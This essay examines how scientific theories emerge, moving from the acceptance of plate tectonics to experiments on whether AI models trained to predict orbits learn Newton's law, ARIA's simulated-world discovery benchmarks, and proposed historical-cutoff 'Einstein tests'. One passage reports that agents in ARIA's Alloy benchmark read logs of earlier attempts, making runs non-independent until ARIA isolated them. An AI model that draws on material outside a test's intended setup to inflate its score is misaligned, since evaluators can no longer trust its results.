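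## The view that communities and instruments make theories

Darwin gathered much of the evidence for natural selection himself, but nobody did that for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates whose movements open oceans, build mountains and cause earthquakes. It depended on fossil collectors, oil-company engineers, naval officers and specialists in the magnetism of rocks, many of whom were not trying to explain the continents. On the most social account of theory-making, a theory appears when a community has enough different ideas and the instruments to choose between them, so it is a mistake to ask what one mind needs.

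### Why geologists rejected continental drift

Many nineteenth-century geologists thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that its surface wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess used this idea to explain why India, Africa and South America have similar fossils. He thought these lands had once been a single continent, parts of which had collapsed to form oceans. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that this theory was failing by the early twentieth century. Physicists had found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, and measurements of gravity showed that continents float on denser rock, so a large piece of a continent could not simply sink.

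In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved apart. This explained the fossils without any sunken land, and also how the climate of one place could have changed so much. The central idea of the later theory was available half a century before most geologists accepted it.

Oreskes rejects the usual explanation for the delay, which is that nobody could say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust. These currents rise under ridges in the ocean floor, sink at deep trenches and carry the continents along between them. Geologists read and cited his papers widely, and today they accept roughly this explanation.

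Oreskes thinks American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their existing beliefs. They held that a good scientist keeps close to the observations and weighs several hypotheses at once, while Wegener seemed to have started with an answer and then looked for evidence. American surveyors had also calculated the effects of floating continents very accurately by assuming that the crust varies in density and not in thickness, but moving continents would squeeze and thicken the crust. Geologists usually worked out ancient climates from fossils by comparison with the present, which would be unreliable if the continents and oceans had been arranged differently. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted these bridges, although the only evidence for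 most of them was the fossils they were supposed to explain.

Other explanations concern the evidence rather than the Americans' principles. Pellegrini (2019) quotes the view that scientists could not test drift rigorously with the techniques they had. The National Center for Science Education's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, where drift explained the most. Wegener also made mistakes, such as estimating that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the real figure is a few centimetres. These explanations are compatible with Oreskes's. The lack of decisive data helps explain why neither Americans nor Europeans could settle the question, while prior beliefs help explain why the Americans were more hostile even though the Europeans had similar instruments.

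### The instruments that mapped the sea floor

The missing data came largely from military work. Harry Hess, an American geologist who commanded a transport ship in the Pacific during the Second World War, kept its echo sounder running day and night between battles. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Harry Hess*, he collected thousands of miles of depth measurements this way, which led him to discover flat-topped mountains under the sea. After the war, the US Navy paid for much more research on the sea floor but kept some of the results secret. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* reports Oreskes's finding that the Navy's scientists could not share depth measurements with colleagues who lacked a security clearance.

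Another instrument was the fluxgate magnetometer, which measures small variations in the Earth's magnetic field. Engineers at Gulf Oil developed it shortly before the war, and the Navy used it to look for submarines. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff later towed one behind a ship off the west coast of North America. Their map, published in 1961, showed long parallel stripes where the field was alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than normal. No one could explain the pattern at the time.

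Meanwhile, British physicists were studying the magnetism of old rocks. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals keep the direction of the Earth's field at that moment. The physicists' measurements suggested that the continents had moved. They also found that the magnetism of some rocks was exactly reversed. Some researchers took this to mean that the Earth's field had reversed many times, but others thought that certain minerals could reverse on their own.

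Hess revived Holmes's idea in a manuscript he circulated in 1959 and published in 1962. He proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks at trenches. In 1961 Robert Dietz published a similar proposal and called it *sea-floor spreading*. LibreTexts' *Harry Hammond Hess* says Hess, like Wegener, met resistance because there was little data to test the idea.

### The explanation of the stripes

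In *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley (1986) recalled becoming obsessed with the stripes. In December 1962 he came across Dietz's paper and saw at once how to explain them. Rock rising at a ridge becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field as it cools, then moves away on both sides. When the field reverses, new rock at the ridge is magnetised in the opposite direction.

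This gives precise predictions. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 2 centimetres a year, the rock that has formed since then should fill a strip about 16 kilometres wide on each side. Further out, the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other, and their widths should be proportional to the times between reversals.

The journal Nature told Morley it had no room for his paper, and a referee for another journal wrote that his idea was "more appropriately discussed at a cocktail party". In September 1963, Nature published the same explanation by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge University.

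The evidence that convinced most geologists arrived within about three years. Walter Pitman, of what is now the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory in New York, found an almost perfectly symmetrical magnetic profile across a ridge. Neil Opdyke's team then found the same sequence of magnetic reversals in cores of ocean mud that other researchers had found in dated lavas on land, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

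In 1967 and 1968, Jason Morgan and, independently, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker turned these findings into a general theory. They treated each plate as a rigid cap sliding over a sphere. Any such movement is a rotation about some axis through the Earth's centre, so a point on the plate moves at the speed

v = ωR sin θ,

where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between the point and the axis. Three numbers, two for the position of the axis and one for the rate, therefore describe the motion of a whole plate. By the early 1970s, plate tectonics unified the earth sciences.

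Morley wrote that the theory would not have existed without the magnetometer, and he was probably right about its timing. But the instruments and the community were not enough, because someone still had to notice that the pieces they provided fitted together. The stripes had been in print for several years, and Morley could not understand why Dietz, who worked among experts on marine magnetism, had missed the explanation. In his later essay *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley gave some of the credit to his unusual training in both physics and geology. He said that physicists and geologists had difficulty communicating, and that he read both literatures.

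### What simultaneous discovery shows

Morley and the Cambridge pair reached the same idea within months of each other, and both relied on Dietz's paper. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected cases like this, which make the discoverer's own abilities seem less important.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that such cases may mean less than they appear to. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly k of them reach for a particular apple is about

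1/(e × k!),

where e is about 2.718. He compared the result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had examined.

| People reaching for the same apple | Apples, by chance | Discoveries in Merton's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close except at the bottom, where some discoveries seem to have been unusually easy to reach. Yet no apple in Price's orchard is certain to be picked, since more than a third go unpicked. The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later used this kind of model to argue that multiple discoveries do not show that discoveries are inevitable. Price chose the numbers of people and apples, so the fit does not prove that chance is the whole explanation.

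The counts of multiple discoveries also don't show that everyone is equally able, since the same pattern could appear if a few people each took part in dozens of them. Merton himself pointed out that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32, with many different people. He concluded that a great scientist does alone what it would otherwise take many others to do, which implies that a community could replace Kelvin, but would need many people to do it.

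Multiple discoveries are also easier to find among narrow results than among whole theories. Vine and Matthews, and independently Morley, explained one map. General relativity had no independent second discoverer, since Hilbert was working from Einstein's ideas.

### Variation and selection

Price's blindfolds resemble a theory of creativity that the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. He argued that new knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*, which requires a source of varied ideas, a consistent way of choosing among them and a way of keeping the ones chosen. By "blind" he meant that people cannot know in advance which ideas will work. The ideas do not have to be random or equally likely. One person's mind can do all three things, as Poincaré believed, but a scientific community can too, since its many researchers produce varied ideas, experiments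 select among them and journals preserve the ones selected.

Simonton developed this into the *equal-odds rule*, the rule that a scientist's number of successes is roughly proportional to the number of attempts. Failures such as Darwin's abandoned theories and Kepler's regular solids would then be a normal part of producing successes. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found partial support for the rule in the careers of thousands of scientists. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. But some scientists' papers consistently received more citations than others', which suggests that scientists differ in more than their number of attempts.

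Critics object that scientists' guesses are far from blind. Maxwell repeatedly repaired his model of vortices, and each repair depended on what had gone wrong before. Campbell replied that useful rules for guessing were themselves selected by earlier trial and error. This reply defends his theory but also makes it hard to refute, and it leaves open how much good guessing contributes to discovery.

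### How a community should divide its efforts

If nobody knows which idea will work, a community should not put everyone on the most likely one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this precise in 1990. Suppose, with invented figures, that six researchers face two rival theories, exactly one of which is true. They agree that A has a 70% chance of being true and B has a 30% chance. If a theory is true, each researcher working on it has an independent 50% chance of finding decisive evidence. When n of them work on A, the community's chance of success is

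0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.5⁶⁻ⁿ).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 68.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 82.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |

The community does best when two people work on a theory that everyone thinks is probably false. It would do worst if every researcher chose the likelier theory, A.

Kitcher argued that ambition can help. If everyone working on the successful theory shares the credit equally, each of the six can expect 11.5% of it when all work on A. Someone who moves to B alone can expect 15%, so somebody should move. A second person would gain nothing by following, so the community ends with five on A and one on B. That split is much better than none, but it is not the best one.

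Ambition doesn't draw scientists to a theory that seems very unlikely. With the same six people, a scientist gains by moving to B only if B has at least about a 25% chance of being true, but the community would benefit from having someone on B whenever its chance is above about 3%. In the United States, continental drift may have fallen between these two thresholds. Disagreement about the odds, which Kitcher's simplest model leaves out, kept the idea alive. Holmes in Britain, Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Reginald Daly at Harvard thought drift much more likely than most American geologists did.

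### Many copies of one model

AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model, and they could assign some to theory B without relying on ambition. But the figures in the table assume that the researchers' attempts are independent. If six copies all pursued theory A by the same steps, they would succeed or fail together, and their chance of success would be 35%, the same as for one copy.

There is evidence that copies repeat one another. In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, the system generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Different models can also give similar answers. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver.

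In *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), the physicist Xiao-Liang Qi writes that models can adopt different personalities on request, but their views on a given problem remain very similar. He thinks this is a serious obstacle to original work. Physics has tens of thousands of researchers with different intuitions about what matters, and the person who makes the crucial step often stands out for interests and taste as well as ability. Qi suggests letting models keep learning from different experiences, as people do. Nobody has shown that this would produce useful disagreement, but it is plausible, since Morley's advantage came from an uncommon education.

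### Whether AI narrows what people study

Similar advice from a few models could also make human researchers more alike. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked it to propose what to investigate.

Studies of published papers disagree about AI's effect on science so far. Hao, Xu and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2026, examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But the range of topics was 4.6% narrower with AI, perhaps because researchers moved towards questions with plenty of data. Most of the period they covered predates LLMs, so their result is mainly about older kinds of machine learning.

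In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the diversity of technical terms in papers changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, they measured how much the terms differed between random pairs from the same discipline and year. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since. An apparent drop in biology and medicine came mostly from standard wording about licences and authors' roles.

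This is good evidence against a large, sudden narrowing across whole disciplines. The measure would probably miss a smaller one, because two random papers in physics already have almost nothing in common. If everyone working on dark matter began to favour the same hypothesis, the average for physics would hardly change.

### When testing is the bottleneck

More ideas help only if someone can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent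 frequent AI users.

The survey did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he suspects many are worth considering. He also reported that about half of the scientists thought AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most said it had broadened research agendas. If most of the waiting hypotheses are safe ones, having many of them would be of little use for finding a major theory.

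In some fields, ideas don't have to wait long to be tested. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first. Robots can do some of the testing in laboratory sciences, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments. Elsewhere, researchers have to choose which ideas to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing each candidate's plausibility and cost against how much the result would reduce uncertainty. This approach would have favoured a survey of the sea floor in the 1930s, since even people who thought continental drift unlikely would have learned a great deal from one.

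Geology shows how much time better thinking can save. A brilliant machine in 1930, given everything in print, might have combined Wegener's evidence with Holmes's currents and proposed something like plate tectonics. But it would have had to wait for the magnetometer or persuade someone to build one. After 1961, when the map of magnetic stripes and Dietz's paper were in print, such a machine could have saved about two years.

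### Theories that may be out of reach of experiment

In fundamental physics, the wait could be much longer. Physicists want a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, but its most distinctive effects should appear at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. A collider that powerful, built with the same magnets, would need a ring thousands of light years around. If there is no other way to test such theories, a machine will face the same obstacle as a person. It could discard theories that contradict themselves or known facts, but several might remain.

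There may be other ways to get evidence about quantum gravity. Some physicists hope to find traces of it in radiation from the early universe. Others plan to test whether gravity can entangle two tiny objects, linking their quantum states. A positive result would show that gravity is not purely classical but would not pick out one theory. Physicists also have unexplained observations to work with, including those that led them to propose dark matter.

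Predictions that something can never be measured have often been wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never know the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun from dark lines in its light. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of those lines by 1815, so much of the evidence was already available when Comte wrote.

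## Whether systems trained to predict find the underlying laws

The data that AI systems learn from may contain evidence of principles nobody has stated. Most of these systems learn by predicting something, such as the next word in a text or the next position of a planet. Some researchers hope that a system that predicts well enough will learn the principles behind what it predicts. If they are right, more data and larger models may be enough to produce theories. Otherwise, people will have to add something, such as built-in assumptions or the ability to experiment.

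Kepler and Newton are the usual example. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be. Newton's theory gives almost the same orbits, but it also applies to tides, cannonballs and spacecraft. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary inventor who presents a mechanical neural network to Rudolf II, the emperor who employed Kepler. One version of the machine uses fitted curves to turn a date directly into a position in the sky, while another calculates the position from a model of the orbit in space. The two could be equally accurate, so the emperor could not tell from their predictions which one he had received.

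### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's mechanics. They generated 10 million sequences, each listing the positions of the star and up to ten planets in an invented solar system, at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer (the kind of neural network used in LLMs) with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

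The model predicted very well, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues investigated what the model had learned by looking at how it generalised from a few examples. Any learner with little data has to guess the rest, and its tendency to favour some guesses over others is called its *inductive bias*. A physicist would base the guesses on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies, which determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave different answers for planets in nearly the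 same situation and similar answers for planets in very different ones.

They also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on thousands of invented systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that described its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

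| Sample | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

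The five formulas are better evidence that the model's answers follow no simple law than that it learned five different ones. The formulas came from random samples of one set of test data, and the same model produced all the answers, so they should have agreed if the model had followed any simple law. Vafa and colleagues instead conclude that the model behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample.

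### What the orbits could have taught it

The force test was also harder than it looks, because the model could not work out a planet's mass from its path. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, for the same reason that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate. The comparison program received the mass directly.

Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem of the missing masses in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. For the formulas, they gave the model two true forces from each test system. They trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong. The missing masses therefore do not seem to explain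 the failure.

A more serious limitation is that predicting the orbits required only Kepler's laws and the mass of the star. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. Newton's theory was valuable because it covered much more than orbits, but a system rewarded only for predicting ellipses does not need a law of gravity. The experiment shows, as Kepler had already demonstrated, that orbits can be predicted well without Newton's law.

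### A model that learned Kepler's ellipses and one that learned forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by another group, traces the failure more specifically to how the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, and the transformer treated each interval as a separate symbol rather than a number, much as an LLM treats words. At the start of training, the model therefore had no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the finished model and found that it had learned the order of the intervals only roughly. As a result, it could not measure distances reliably, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

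In a simpler test with motion along a line, the map improved more and more slowly as data was added. Reducing the number of intervals from 7,000 to 128 helped much more. This is some evidence against relying on scale alone, though the models in these tests were small.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that the models would learn to correct small errors. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The researchers tested this by trying to calculate various quantities as weighted sums of the activity inside each network. They recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately from a model that could use 100 past positions, and the reverse from a model that could use only two.

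Two positions lead to forces because of how Newton's mechanics works. If the positions are a short time Δt apart, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1 and speed 1, and a model receives its position every 0.2 units of time. The previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and the current one is (1, 0). In a straight line, the planet would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.04 towards the star, which equals the planet's acceleration, 1, multiplied by 0.2². A model given only two positions has to work out this acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, but a model given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

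The model that was given more past positions predicted better, because noise in a few positions hardly affects an ellipse fitted to a hundred of them. Anyone who chose between the two models by their accuracy on orbits would choose Kepler's approach over Newton's, so better predictions do not always bring a system closer to the underlying law.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't show that a transformer can find Newton's approach unaided. They chose two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two. All their planets also circled the same star, so the model did not have to handle different masses. They speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of motion.

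### Whether a law could be present but hidden

Vafa and colleagues' tests may have missed a law that their model had learned. They tested what the model did after a short period of further training, which may not have taught it to use everything it had learned. Liu and colleagues looked inside their own models and found traces of the force even in the one that had mainly learned ellipses.

Looking inside a network has the opposite weakness, because a quantity may be easy to calculate from the network's activity even though the network never uses it. Researchers may be able to recover several different descriptions of the same system this way, so finding one does not show that the network's predictions depend on it. They also have to know what they are looking for, which they would not with an undiscovered law.

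Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello shows more clearly what partial knowledge looks like. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' preferred next moves were almost always legal. When they further trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

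The information it kept was still useful. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict can evidently teach a model a good deal about a system without teaching it the whole structure. Even if a model contains a complete law, scientists can use it only if the model applies it to new problems or someone extracts it.

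### Supplying most of Newton's framework

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted the law of gravity from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, three years before Vafa and colleagues' study. They trained the network on 30 years of the motions of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they designed the network so that it could learn little except a force law.

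| What they built in | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| One function calculates the influence between every pair of bodies | The network cannot use a different law for each planet |
| The total influence on a body, divided by a number belonging to that body, gives its acceleration (Newton's second law) | The influence acts as a force and the number as a mass |
| Two bodies influence each other equally and in opposite directions (Newton's third law) | The network needs to calculate only one force for each pair |
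| The network receives only distances and directions between bodies, and training rotates the whole system at random | The law cannot depend on a special place or direction in space |

The network still had to find the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. After training it, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the part that calculates forces. The program tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity.

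The network's estimates of the masses were wrong by an average of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced its force function with Newton's formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network they had extracted it from. The masses of Mercury and Venus remained hard to estimate, because neither has a moon and both have little effect on the other bodies.

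The method did find a law, but the researchers had supplied much of the theory. Newton had to formulate the second and third laws, and to suspect that one force governs both planets and moons. Lemos and colleagues gave the network all of this, along with convenient coordinates. They acknowledge that the method worked only because of such assumptions, and argue that no method can discover a theory without making some.

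The data also followed the law that the program was supposed to find, because the positions came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates them using a model of gravity fitted to observations. This made them cleaner than any data Tycho or Newton had.

Built-in structure is most useful when the general framework is right and one part is missing, but it could be a handicap when the framework is wrong. A network that had to explain every acceleration by forces between bodies in flat space could fit Mercury's orbit by changing the force law slightly, as Asaph Hall did in 1894, but it could not represent Einstein's explanation.

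### Artificial worlds with hidden laws

The systems in these experiments learned from data that people had collected or generated. LLM agents can also choose what to observe. To test whether this helps, researchers have built simulated worlds with invented laws, so that an agent cannot succeed by recalling known ones.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes two such tests. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built a system called Albert in which an LLM plays several roles. An "explorer" makes the first observations, a "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" picks an experiment, and a "technician" carries it out. A "chronicler" summarises the records when they become too long. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

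In the Albert benchmark, the system investigates five worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments. ARIA has not published the rules, to keep them out of the training data of later models. ARIA gave each model three attempts at each world and counted the rules it found in its best attempt.

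| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

On these figures, GPT-5.5 found no more than about 18 of roughly 25 rules. No model found certain rules in ecology, genetics and physics. ARIA tested models from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards and reports a significant improvement during the six months before June 2026.

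The scoring is generous, because ARIA counts only the best of three attempts and does not penalise false rules. A model could raise its score by proposing many rules, some of them right. A scientist in a new field would have no list of true rules to check against. Even so, finding all five unfamiliar rules in one world by experiment is strong evidence that LLM agents can do more than repeat laws from their training data.

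In the second test, the Alloy benchmark, an agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best possible material and scores well if it finds a good mixture in few experiments. ARIA ran each of four models 50 times in several versions of the system. In some versions the model could write and run its own programs, and in others it could keep notes on good strategies from one attempt to the next. These additions helped surprisingly little. Some models wrote useful optimisation programs, while others spent much of the run debugging elaborate ones or relied on strategies that no longer suited the problem.

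An agent can do well on Alloy by finding an excellent mixture without knowing why it works, just as animal breeders got good results before anyone understood inheritance. A high score would be commercially valuable, but it would not show that the agent had a theory.

In early runs, agents sometimes looked through the logs of previous attempts for clues. ARIA notes that this was sensible, since old records are evidence and nothing prevented the agents from reading them. But the attempts were no longer independent, and a high score might reflect experiments from an earlier attempt. ARIA therefore isolated the runs and restricted the agents' memory.

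### A correct formula with an incomplete explanation

Other benchmarks test explanations as well as formulas. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) includes a two-dimensional world in which gravity is proportional to 1/r instead of 1/r². In two dimensions, a body's influence spreads around a circle, whose circumference grows with r, rather than over a sphere, whose area grows with r². One agent found the 1/r law and gave this reason for it. The judge agreed with that part of the explanation but gave it only 4 out of 10 overall, so an agent can evidently find the right formula without fully explaining how a world works.

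Agents can also get stuck near a good answer. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) records a run in which several agents with different assigned personalities tried to find a law of motion. Their best law explained about 94% of the movement. Their 38 proposals took only eight mathematical forms, and 18 shared the same one. The software told them that they were repeating the same idea and should build on what they had learned. Si and colleagues found the same lack of variety in research ideas, and here experiments were available to show that the favourite idea was incomplete.

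All of these worlds are easier than nature in that their designers know a short list of rules exists and provide instruments that can reveal it. An agent that finds every rule has shown that it can experiment and generalise, but it has not had to decide which phenomena belong together or invent a way to measure something. Still, these tests come closer to theory-making than predicting orbits does, because the agent has to state what it has found.

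### Whether the results apply to the largest models

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that Vafa and colleagues' transformer was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest LLMs and should not count as a "foundation model". It was also trained only on orbits, while an LLM is trained on physics textbooks, computer code and much else. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a model with those resources could do.

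Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with a number for each of ten of them, and told it to predict the numbers for the rest. The numbers were gravitational forces, but the researchers did not tell the models this. Most of the predictions were poor.

The relation was not hard to use once someone had recognised it. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet is 26.99 units from the sun when the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. At the last position, the distance is 25.62. If the number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, it should now be

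2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)² = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Their failure resembles that of the people who knew the fortress story but did not apply it to the tumour. This makes it weaker evidence about whether a model can discover a law that was not in its training data. Writing out hundreds of precise numbers may also have caused some of the errors.

Models have improved greatly since then. The physicists Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take an expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. When the experts rechecked the answers where they and Astra disagreed, they repeatedly found mistakes of their own. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, according to *Определена отрасль знаний,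 где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article.

A model that can do this has no trouble applying Newton's law. But in such problems the general theory is usually known, and the hard part is working out what follows from it. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a similar case in particle physics, where GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula and another OpenAI model proved it. Physicists had long assumed that the quantity the formula describes was zero. The formula corrected that assumption without changing the existing theory.

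LLMs also learn physics differently from the orbit model. They are trained to predict text by people who already knew the laws, so they can pick up a law by reading a statement of it. The orbit experiments suggest that small transformers are weak at induction, since they had plenty of data and still did not arrive at the general law. Zahavy's claim that generative AI has mastered induction and lacks only abduction therefore seems too strong for these models. An LLM agent can get around this weakness by writing a program to fit formulas or by designing an experiment, as the agents in ARIA's worlds did, but it then relies on much more than its training in prediction.

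Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that his group was asking only whether AI had moved from prediction to understanding yet, not whether it ever could. In a Chinese newspaper article, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan recommends scoring such systems on a theory's simplicity and the range of things it explains, as well as on accuracy. Liu and colleagues' force model could have scored higher on range than the more accurate ellipse model, but only if the test had included something besides planets, such as a falling stone.

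## Whether a model trained only on old texts can rediscover a theory

In a *historical-cutoff test*, researchers train a model only on texts from before a discovery and then check whether it can make that discovery. As with an invented world, the researchers know the laws and the model does not, but here the laws are real. The researchers have to train the model from scratch because a current LLM's training data already contains the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current LLM to behave as if it knew nothing after a certain date does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

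### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026, in a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). He suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities. He thought a system that could pass was still a few years away. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called it the "Einstein Test" and expected AGI some time after 2030.

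The choice of year largely determines what the test measures.

| Texts end with | Already in print | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Lorentz's equations, and Poincaré's account of clocks set by light signals | That local time is simply time |
| 1906 | Special relativity | That gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and everything in the next row |
| 1911 | The equivalence principle, and a first prediction that gravity bends light | That gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and the equations for it |

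A model trained on texts up to 1911 could read about the equivalence principle, the step Zahavy thinks LLMs cannot make. A test of his claim should use texts that end in 1906.

### A test with a research assistant

David Benrimoh of McGill University, the computer scientist David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller design for such a test in May 2026. Developers first submit a description of their system and how they train it. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough the system has not seen and collects all the knowledge available before it. The system can learn from this material and consult it during the test. The examiners also tell the system what problems scientists of the time faced.

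The system can also request experimental results. A team of experts acts as its research assistant and supplies any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was beyond the techniques of the time, the team says so, and the system can design its own approach, which the team must carry out. The test ends when the system reports that it has finished, presents a wrong answer as right, or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better. Benrimoh and colleagues leave open how much time the system should get and how many breakthroughs it should have to reproduce. They suggest that a system that passes should move on to today's unsolved problems.

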